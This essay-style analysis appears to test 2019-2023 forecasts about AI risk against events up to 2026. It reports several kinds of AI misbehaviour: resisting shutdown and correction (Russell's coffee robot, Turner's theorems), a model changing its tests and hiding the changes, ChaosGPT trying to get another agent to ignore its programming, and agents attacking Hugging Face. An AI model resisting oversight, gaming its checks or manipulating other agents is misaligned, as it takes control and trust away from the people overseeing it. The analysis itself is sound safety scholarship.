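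The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000 a year, about what a company might pay a well-qualified person. OpenAI doesn't pay itself list prices, so these figures are a better measure of use than of cost. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day among the heaviest users. The Rundown AI also describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent said, hypothetically, that they would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

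Working without help, the agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, as the company had reported, and 35% of those that take four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Some of the improvement since March may come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents.

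At these success rates, Amdahl's law isn't yet the main constraint, because a researcher loses more time to the agent's failures than to checking its work. Suppose a task takes her three hours to do and half an hour to check, and she does it herself whenever the agent fails. With a 46% success rate, she spends 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours on average, which makes her 1.4 times as fast as working alone. At 90%, she would spend 0.8 hours and be 3.75 times as fast. At 100%, she would spend only the half hour of checking and reach the limit of six times as fast. For now, she has good reason to stay involved.

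### Which forecast the agents match

Much of this looks like Drexler's picture. Agents split a job into parts, and some start further agents to do them, while people make the largest decisions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI describes a similar division of work at Anthropic, where Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

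In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's managers used their authority to stop reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. They found it harder to slow the work as a whole. When they restricted the Astra model in August, the computing power devoted to that class of model fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers moved most of the freed capacity to other models.

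Drexler was also right that AI would speed up its own development through a research process rather than through a lone machine rewriting itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. By the company's index, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision. Some of the ratings behind the index came from Claude.

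The best evidence so far that automated research makes AI improve faster is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and that the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

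Gwern's forecast fits other features better. Users adopted agents as soon as they worked well enough, at least in software, and reinforcement learning on actions and results made models better at hard problems. Agents have also started to contribute ideas. In 2019 Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. OpenAI's staff sampled ideas from the work behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for pretraining that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained that the agents had poor research judgment, though one researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

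Drexler was most wrong about specialization. He thought developers would do best to build broad ability out of specialized parts, and many readers pictured a separate model trained for each job. Companies instead train one general model and use it in many products. When several agents divide up a task, they are often copies of the same model with different instructions.

This weakens his case for safety, even though he had allowed that a service might have very broad knowledge. A program that can only translate can't break into a server, whatever goes wrong, but a general model working as a translator may well know how, and only its training, instructions and limited access prevent it from doing so. Drexler also argued that, under the right conditions, developers could readily prevent collusion among AI systems by using varied systems to check one another, but copies of one model provide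 much less variety.

The time limits on tasks are also loosening. OpenAI's automated research intern can take on jobs that would take a skilled person a few days, and a personal agent such as Meta's Muse handles its user's email with no end date, although each message is a bounded task.

Drexler's forecast about specialization has *failed*. His prediction that research would speed up without a self-rewriting agent is *borne out*. For now, so is his prediction that senior people would keep strategic decisions for themselves. His claim that an agent with broad goals of its own would add little is *still untested*, because he made it about a world that already has superintelligent services. Gwern's forecast about demand is *borne out* in software, but much less so among consumers. The further claim that people will drop out of the loop altogether is *still untested*.

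Drexler's economic argument also fits some customers better than others. A hospital has good reasons to keep choosing among options, since it has to consider its patients, regulators and reputation. Someone who just wants more money may not care to choose anything. That person would greatly value an agent told to earn as much as possible with almost no supervision, and such an agent would have an open-ended goal from the start.

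## Zador and LeCun, 2019: no drive to dominate will be built in

In 2019, AI researchers argued publicly about whether a money-making agent of this kind would resist its owner. On September 26, Yann LeCun posted a link on Facebook to a short essay he had written with Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. LeCun had recently shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A commenter asked him about an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. The commenter wrote that it would resist a shutdown because a shutdown would interfere with its goal, and complained that LeCun had never addressed this. Stuart Russell and Bengio joined the thread, which grew much longer than the essay.

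### The essay's argument

In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, Zador and LeCun asked why an intelligent machine would want to take over the world, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films, and answered that it wouldn't. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and skills and to use them in pursuit of a goal. It is a means and doesn't supply the goal.
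2. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate, because natural selection wired these wants into their nervous systems.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. They therefore have no instinct to survive or dominate, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.
5. So even if superintelligent robots one day fight a world war, they "will remain under our command".

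The claim about intelligence is close to Bostrom's first thesis, and Pinker had made the evolutionary point in 2015. The claim about natural selection is true but less reassuring now than in 2019, because reinforcement learning also selects for whatever scores well, and language models learn from text written by people, who are themselves products of natural selection.

The main gap is between the last two steps. A machine, like Omohundro's chess robot, can pursue exactly the goal people gave it and still not be under their command. Zador and LeCun didn't discuss instrumental subgoals in the essay. They mentioned Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, but many of Asimov's plots are about how such rules go wrong.

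As evidence, they wrote that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males fight, over access to females. Zador and LeCun concluded that the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

This is decent evidence for the narrow claim that an animal can be intelligent without a drive to dominate. Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, so if only the males fight for rank, intelligence can't be the whole cause. Two species are a small sample, and Zador and LeCun could have chosen others that fit their argument less well. Female African savanna elephants, for instance, do have matriarchs. But even one intelligent animal with no interest in dominance is enough to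 establish the claim.

It doesn't show that an animal without a dominance drive is safe to live beside. People have cleared much of the orangutans' forest for timber and palm oil. Few wanted power over the orangutans, and most probably never thought about them. They wanted the land, and the orangutans couldn't stop them. Bostrom and Omohundro were worried about this sort of harm.

### Russell's coffee robot

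Russell answered with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He described it as a Markov decision process, a list of the situations an agent can be in, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and the reward for it. In his example, a person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. Russell wrote that however small the chance of a shutdown, the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. He called this a simple mathematical observation.

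In a slightly milder version of Russell's example, the robot can disable its own off switch. Let the coffee be worth 1, let *p* = 0.01 be the chance that someone switches the robot off before it delivers, and let *c* be the reward the robot loses by disabling the switch, perhaps through lost time. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*, or 0.99. If it disables the switch, its expected reward is 1 − *c*. So it disables the switch whenever *c* is less than *p*. It does so when *c* is 0.002, because 0.998 is more than 0.99, but not when *c* is 0.05. In Russell's version, the robot loses nothing by pressing the button, so any chance of a shutdown is enough to make it do so.

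Nothing in this calculation stands for hatred, ambition or fear of death.

LeCun's remedy was to add safeguard terms. Suppose the engineers subtract 10 points if the robot disables its switch. The robot might also lock the kitchen door behind it, or tell its owner that the switch is broken. With some invented costs, its options look like this:

| Plan | Chance of shutdown | Cost | Score without safeguard | Score with safeguard |
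|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just fetch the coffee | 1% | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Disable the switch | 0% | 0.002 | 0.998 | −9.002 |
| Lock the door | 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Lie about the switch | 0.4% | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

With the safeguard, the robot leaves the switch alone, as the engineers wanted, but it locks the door instead, or lies if they penalize that too.

A more general term works better. Suppose the robot loses 2 points for each point by which it lowers the chance of a shutdown. Locking the door cuts that chance by 0.009, which lowers that plan's score by 0.018 to 0.978. Disabling the switch also scores 0.978 and lying scores 0.983, so just fetching the coffee scores highest. But the robot now needs a reliable way to estimate how each action affects the chance of a shutdown, and the term covers only that effect, so it wouldn't stop the robot from knocking over a child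 on the way to the kitchen.

### LeCun's five replies

Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell, and LeCun gave five reasons not to worry:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself, and its owner can turn it off.
2. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. They would have to be rather incompetent not to include a way of adding new terms when the machine misbehaves.
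4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and people can attack its hardware. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine built only to neutralize the dangerous one would win, given similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

He said he understood instrumental subgoals perfectly well, but thought they mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Pinker had made the same objection.

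LeCun is right that the robot has no reason to disable its off switch once it has delivered the coffee. It already has its point, so disabling the switch would only leave it worse off. But it has a strong reason if the job continues. Suppose the robot is to bring coffee on 1,000 mornings, with a 1% chance each morning that someone switches it off for good before it delivers. If it leaves the switch alone, it will deliver about 99 coffees on average. If it disables the switch, it will deliver all 1,000. Disabling the switch is therefore worth about 901 coffees, compared with a hundredth of a coffee when there is only one to deliver. LeCun's reply works for bounded tasks, but much less well for the stock-market machine the commenter had asked about.

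Adding new terms to the objective later works only if the machine doesn't block the change. LeCun thought machines would be much easier to correct than people, because engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly, while laws and upbringing influence a person only from outside. But an update that makes the robot fetch less coffee would lower its score on its present objective, just as a shutdown would. If blocking the update would lower that score by less than the update itself, the robot scores higher by blocking it.

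Attacking the hardware would stop a single robot in a kitchen, but it is less clear what to attack if the machine is a program with copies on many computers.

LeCun had compared the second machine to a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes fake pictures and another learns to spot them. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against an unchanging judge ends up making the same thing over and over. Russell found the idea of armed guard robots terrifying. Bengio took him to mean that the guards could have badly chosen goals of their own, as well as weapons. LeCun's premise about specialized machines has also weakened since 2019, as has Drexler's forecast about specialization.

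Zador made a different objection, that killing people is a possible solution to the robot's problem but rarely a good one. People may retaliate against a robot that isn't all-powerful, or build other robots to protect themselves. An all-powerful robot has endless gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He compared Russell's solution to answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4.

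The coffee arithmetic partly supports Zador. If attacking the owner carries even a 2% chance of retaliation that stops the delivery, the robot loses an expected 0.02, more than the 0.01 it could gain. But Russell pointed out that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Zador's plan was better for the robot than attacking, but it left the robot's reason to prevent a shutdown in place.

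### Clicks, oil and Bengio's summary

LeCun compared a superintelligent machine without safeguards to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, also wondered why people would build machines that weren't aligned with their values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied. He said the textbooks assume that the designer knows the right objective and can write it down.

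LeCun then brought up Russell's best example, the story about clicks that Russell later retold to Pinker. To show that companies fix bad objectives, LeCun wrote that Facebook had dropped clicks as an objective and later, about two years before the exchange, had dropped time spent in the app as well. Russell answered that the company had given the wrong objective to a system that was not very intelligent but was very powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day.

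LeCun called the story unremarkable. He wrote that nobody can foresee all the effects of an incentive, so people have to be able to update objectives and should do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought he and Russell agreed about that but disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and somehow impossible to correct.

The example supports Russell on one question and LeCun on another. Highly paid engineers didn't have to be stupid to use a poor objective for years on one of the most widely used systems in the world, so Russell was right that ordinary competence doesn't prevent the mistake. But they did change the objective, and the ranking program, which had no representation of the possibility that it could be changed, did nothing to stop them. LeCun's confidence in corrections is based on experience with programs like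 this one.

He also wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. He argued that people created corporations to make profits, and that oil companies had defended their profits so well that the rest of humanity was losing.

Summing up, Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people could handle machines whose goals don't quite match their own. He wasn't sure they could, but thought it reasonable to hope so. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not. Russell's reluctance is easy to understand, since a 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about eight million deaths on average.

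He also raised a worry that neither side had said much about, that even if a safe method exists, a single person might ignore it out of stupidity or greed for power. LeCun's reply about the unbelievably stupid assumes that no such person, at Facebook or anywhere else, will be in a position to build the machine. Bengio has since become one of the most prominent people warning of superintelligent machines that preserve themselves and deceive people. Fortune (2026) reports that his optimism rose "by a big margin" over the previous year because his research at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, points to a technical solution.

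### "Essentially no AI system today is autonomous"

Near the end of the thread, LeCun argued that the AI systems of 2019 had no way to depart spontaneously from their objectives. Engineers trained them in advance to do well on some objective, and in use they carried out the task without referring to it. A program that labels photographs, for instance, doesn't search for other ways to reduce its error rate. LeCun said nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching an objective in the real world, and that until somebody had the beginnings of one, the people in the thread were "arguing about the sex of angels". He said such machines existed only in games and simple simulations, because they learned too slowly for anything else.

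This was an accurate description of 2019, and it explains why he found the discussion so tiresome. But the inference about training in advance has held up badly. Developers still train most agents in advance, and an agent's internal numbers usually stay fixed while it works. The agent can nevertheless find new ways to reach a goal by reacting to the results of its actions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

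### Turner's theorems

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, had spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove that agents with many different goals would seek power. When the debate broke out on Facebook, he wished he were months further along. That December, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) released the first version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The paper cites Zador and LeCun among those who think fears of power-seeking machines may come from imagining machines as people. Turner and his colleagues set out to show that the tendency to seek power comes from the environment instead.

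Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in any one of three rooms. Each of the four outcomes has a different reward, from 1 to 4, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. With 99 rooms, staying on would be best in 99% of cases. The agent avoids shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because shutdown is one outcome and staying on leads to many.

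The theorems make this general. They apply when two actions lead to separate parts of an environment, and one part contains a copy of every option in the other, perhaps with extra ones. For any set of rewards, at least as many ways of reshuffling them among the states favor the action with more options as favor the other. Turner and his co-authors use Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost kills the player at once, the game stays frozen on its final screen, but a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. So for most ways of scoring the game, including ones unrelated to eating dots, a player who cares about long-run average score should avoid immediate death.

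They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it for a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which they subtract because the agent has no control over it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts one step later compared with now. E is the average over the goals the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

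So power can be useful to an agent that has no drive to dominate, and this doesn't depend on a hand-picked example. The theorems don't establish that real AI systems will seek power, and Turner and his co-authors were fairly open about this. They assumed an agent that always acts optimally in a fully observable environment with a finite number of states. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and designers usually try to specify good rewards rather than picking them at random. The claim that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is only a conjecture in the paper.

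Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed some of these limits in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their result applies to retargetable agents, meaning those that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing some setting, such as the goal. It doesn't apply to a program that picks the same outcome whatever its settings. Most settings lead a retargetable agent to the larger set of outcomes, even if it chooses rather badly.

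### What the counting leaves out

Turner later sharply criticized his own theorems. In a footnote added to the first paper, he and his colleagues warn that they had assumed a trained agent's goals match the rewards used in training, which is roughly true of some chess programs but not of other systems. Turner came to see reward mainly as a number that controls how strongly training adjusts a network, and said he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power.

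He also stopped trusting this sort of counting as a guide to what training produces. Researchers once trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. Almost every mathematical function that fits those examples gives wrong answers to the nearly 100 million other sums. Judging by the count, one would expect the network to fail on new sums, but it learned to add. So even if most possible goals favor staying switched on, training may still be unlikely to produce one of them. Turner still worries about what people will choose to build, specifically that they will turn models into agents and put them in charge of large projects.

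In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it by any means necessary. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that machines will lack such restraints or that the restraints will be too weak.

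He also proposes a test called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and there are still only three rooms, the best outcome is in Dreamland in about 97% of reward assignments. By Turner's counting, most agents would then go there, which would give the danger an easy fix. If the counting is wrong because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the original count of rooms against one shutdown state doesn't predict much either.

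This is a good objection to treating the theorems as a forecast. It doesn't help the 2019 essay much, because Russell's robot has a reason to disable its off switch whatever most other robots would do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may predict little, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what the agent wants. He finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. LeCun could accept most of this and reply that people won't give a machine such a chance.

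LeCun also argued on Facebook that instrumental subgoals influence behavior much less than built-in drives do. Otherwise, he said, orangutans would dominate one another. But orangutans may have little to gain from dominance, since they live mostly alone. It is encouraging for anyone trying to design a machine without a drive to dominate that an intelligent animal can do without dominance, but a machine that can plan further ahead than an orangutan and has more to gain may behave differently. Researchers have since gathered more direct evidence by testing AI models for self-preservation in the laboratory.

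### LeCun's own autonomous machines

In June 2022, LeCun published the kind of design he had said nobody had, in a long proposal called *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The proposed machine has a model that predicts what will happen if it takes a given action, and a part that scores the predicted result. It searches for the series of actions with the best score and then carries them out. In slides for a Harvard talk (LeCun (2024)), he called this "objective-driven AI" and listed safety "by design, not by fine-tuning" among its requirements. While still at Meta (formerly Facebook), he described the same idea to a Paris audience in a talk partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He called the goal advanced machine intelligence, or AMI.

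LeCun explains the method at more length in an interview with Google's James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A person specifies a target state, and the machine works out a sequence of actions to reach it. The machine learns a simplified description that leaves out whatever it can't predict, much as a physicist describes a gas by its pressure and temperature instead of tracking each molecule. LeCun considers it hopeless to predict every detail of a video frame. He thinks language models lack this sort of planning, and that training them on expert answers can never cover all the questions people ask.

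A machine of this kind fits Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system. To make it safe, LeCun proposes that the search must also satisfy guardrails, which are the same thing as safeguard terms. This has an advantage over training a language model to behave, because the machine checks every plan just before it acts and a user can't talk it out of checking. But the check can fail if the machine's predictions or its definition of harm are wrong. Suppose the guardrails miss one harmful plan in 1,000, and the machine searches a million plans, of which 10,000 are harmful and score better than any harmless one. About ten harmful plans get through, and the machine picks the highest-scoring one. The more plans the machine searches, the more likely it is to find a harmful one that the guardrails miss.

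LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which plans to build these machines. They are meant to learn how the physical world works from live sensor data rather than from text alone (Becher 2026, *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*). The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money (Hawley 2026, *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion*). In a text reposted on Conffab, it describes agentic systems that plan actions "to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails", for uses such as factories, robots and healthcare. That suggests bounded tasks, which is consistent with what LeCun told Russell about the delivered coffee. Since LeCun's own company plans to build autonomous machines, their design is no longer too remote to discuss.

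He still expects people to stay in charge. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that humans would remain the "apex species", because AI would be like a brilliant member of a politician's staff who doesn't want the politician's job. One reader replied that dictators often start out in that position. In the interview with LeCun and Manyika, he compares future AI systems to research assistants who may be better scientists than their supervisor, and says that "we will still be their boss". He admits that the comparison with doctoral students is imperfect, because a doctorate is meant to make the student independent. He also says that scientists make breakthroughs only when managers give them a great deal of freedom. If the same is true of machines, people will have a reason to supervise them less.

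As Zador and LeCun expected, the main developers have had no reason to build in a wish to dominate. This is *true but no answer to the worry*, because the coffee robot doesn't need such a wish to be dangerous. LeCun's claim that only the unbelievably stupid would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards is *still untested*, because no such machine exists. So is his claim that people would have to design an existential threat on purpose. The promise that robots will remain under our command was also about superintelligent machines, but much weaker agents have already attacked Hugging Face without anyone commanding them to.

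### Zador and the uses of instinct

Zador has admitted a different mistake. In a podcast interview, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), he recalls insisting, until the week he first tried ChatGPT, that a language model with no experience of the physical world could never be any good. He had argued about it with people at Google and DeepMind who were already using such models. "Yes, I was wrong," he says. He used to stump the models by asking what was wrong with making shoelaces from uncooked spaghetti, until GPT-4 answered at length.

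In the same interview he calls alignment "in some sense, the most fundamental" of the questions on which biology might help AI. He is partly referring to how an animal balances many aims at once, such as eating, staying safe and finding a mate, without letting any one take over, which a robot that cares only about coffee can't do.

Zador took the idea further at a workshop on neuroscience and AI in August 2025. In a statement collected in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), he suggests that social instincts and the domestication of animals could inspire ways to align AI. In 2019 he had been reassured that machines hadn't evolved our bad instincts, but they haven't evolved any good ones either. Leaving a wolf untrained in fierceness doesn't make it a dog, and people spent thousands of years breeding dogs to get along with them.

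Another participant, Alexander Ororbia, a computer scientist at the Rochester Institute of Technology, draws on biology to propose machines organized around survival, starting from "prime directives" such as preserving their own identity and organization. He thinks this would make them more adaptable and use less energy. A robot built this way would have a reason to protect its off switch even after finishing its task. This is only a proposal, and a wish to survive is not a wish to dominate. But Zador and LeCun had argued in their essay that AI has no survival instinct because it never needed one, and Ororbia recommends giving it one for good engineering reasons.

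## Andreessen, 2023: AI has no goals, and the people who gave it some

Four years after Zador and LeCun's essay, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen denied that AI has goals at all, whereas LeCun had accepted that a machine has an objective and trusted people to choose it sensibly. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published on June 6, 2023, Andreessen wrote that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you". His reason was that "it's not alive", and he thought a machine was no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

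Andreessen argued from evolution, as Pinker, Zador and LeCun had, and described AI as mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control. He complained that people who feared AI never said what evidence would prove them wrong, and compared them to an apocalyptic cult. He said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and he couldn't let it continue (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

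Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from a fellow investor, proposed a prize for fitting so many questionable assumptions into one short sentence. It added that the sentence was all Andreessen had to say about the danger itself, and that his other arguments were about the people who worried about it. That is a little unfair, since he also gave the evolutionary argument and reasonably asked for a testable hypothesis.

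### Wanting and steering

The sentence conflates two meanings of "goal". One is a felt want, an experience such as hunger or fear. The other is a target that steers behavior, so that the system keeps adjusting what it does to reach the same result. A heat-seeking missile isn't alive and presumably wants nothing, but it turns when the aircraft turns.

An obstacle can show whether something is steering toward a goal. If a slice of bread jams in a toaster, the toaster keeps heating and burns it. A robot asked for toast would try to free the slice or look for another toaster. Being alive matters at most to goals that are felt, and Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee robot needed only a target. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could feel anything, but we can predict where the missile will go without settling that question.

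Training can also give a system a target nobody intended. If Anyone Builds It cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Anthropic documented that the model sometimes got code past its tests by returning the expected answers directly or by changing the tests. Some users reported that it hid these tricks in other files. They wanted working code and hadn't asked it to cheat, but its behavior kept tending toward passing the tests.

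On a generous reading, Andreessen meant only that AI won't develop motives of its own, which is close to Etzioni's point about the calculator. He didn't predict that people would never give it goals. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) quotes his concession that criminals, terrorists and hostile states would find AI useful. He thought it was too late to ban AI, because it is only math and code and anyone can get hold of it. If anyone can, someone will eventually give an AI a bad goal.

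The stronger forecast, that no one would give an AI an open-ended goal, is closer to LeCun's "unbelievably stupid" remark. People had started giving AIs such goals two months before Andreessen's essay came out.

### How to tell whether a goal is open-ended

An instruction can lack a natural stopping point because no amount counts as enough, or because there is no time at which the job is over.

| | Ends at a set time | Runs until someone stops it |
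|---|---|---|
| **Some amount is enough** | Fix this bug tonight | Keep my inbox sorted |
| **More is always better** | Earn the most you can in a year | Earn as much as you can |

The bottom row is the worrying one because extra resources nearly always help a system whose goal is to get as much of something as possible. Staying switched on helps a system sort an inbox, but having more money or computers than sorting requires does not.

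A system with a deadline still has a reason to avoid being shut down early. In a simulation that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI for safety, has run since 2025, the best model on record by September 2026 made a profit of about $15,000 in a year, or $41 a day. If a system's only goal is a high final balance, a shutdown on the first morning would cost it the whole $15,000, and one on the last morning would cost it $41. Its reason to avoid a shutdown weakens as the deadline approaches, but it is strong for most of the year.

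Giving a language model an open-ended instruction also doesn't guarantee that it will keep pursuing the goal. Some models that were told to earn as much as possible have given their stock away or done nothing for two days.

### ChaosGPT

Auto-GPT, free software that appeared in spring 2023, was an early version of the loop that turns a language model into an agent. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* explains, the user supplied only a high-level goal, and the model wrote a plan and carried it out. It could search the web, save notes to files and start other agents to help. The program normally needed the user's approval before each action, but not in "continuous mode". The Quint's *There's an AI bot named ChaosGPT* quotes the warning that this mode might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

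One user accepted the warning and, in a video posted on April 5, 2023, gave a version of Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The user also described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

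ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. It decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. It then started a second agent to help with the research. When that agent replied that it was devoted to peace, ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its programming, failed, and went back to searching the web by itself. This was steering in the sense of the jammed toast example, though ChaosGPT did it poorly. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reported that the total effect was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

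Destroying humanity is a bounded task because it ends when everyone is dead, so a bounded task can still be dangerous. Dominance and immortality are open-ended because a system has to maintain them forever. The program had live internet access, so this was more than a simulation, but the user was clearly performing for an audience. The user could have stopped it by closing the program, and OpenAI could have cut off its access to the model.

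The stunt also bears on the skeptics' first claim, Zador and LeCun's prediction that no one would build in a drive to dominate. Taken literally, that prediction failed in less than four years, when someone told a machine to seek dominance as an end in itself. But a line in a prompt is much less deeply built in than an instinct. The user could delete it at any time, and the company that trained the underlying model had steered it away from such goals, as the peaceable second agent shows. The Center for AI Safety noted that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate a weapon. The episode is therefore good evidence that someone will try this, but it provides almost none about what a capable machine would do.

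### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a model in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, made the model the owner of a vending machine, with the task "to generate profits" by stocking popular products. The model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and no level of profit would complete the task.

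The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same model that had cheated on coding tests. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others asked for them too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into giving them discounts and free goods. It didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, saying only that it would keep the request in mind.

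On March 31 it invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The shop lost money. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree to requests.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes a better-run business. Newer models ran the shop with software to track customers and costs, and Anthropic prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

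Claudius also got an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash told Claudius to "Build the empire" but approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied. Some nights the two exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. They were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

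The shop had real customers, but it was an experiment inside the company that made the model, and people could stop it at almost every point. Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves, and Claudius could not pay for anything without going through a person. When an employee convinced Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had won an election for chief executive, the people overseeing the project took back control.

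Nearly all the trouble came from an agent that was too eager to please, roughly the opposite of the sociopath Omohundro described. Anthropic was not wholly reassured, and wrote that more capable AIs might one day have reason to acquire resources without human oversight.

### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which the model has no friendly colleagues. It gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. Andon Labs instructs it to maximize its profits and warns that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end. The model finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, sets prices, handles complaints and pays $2 a day for the spot. Some suppliers cheat, and others go out of business. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

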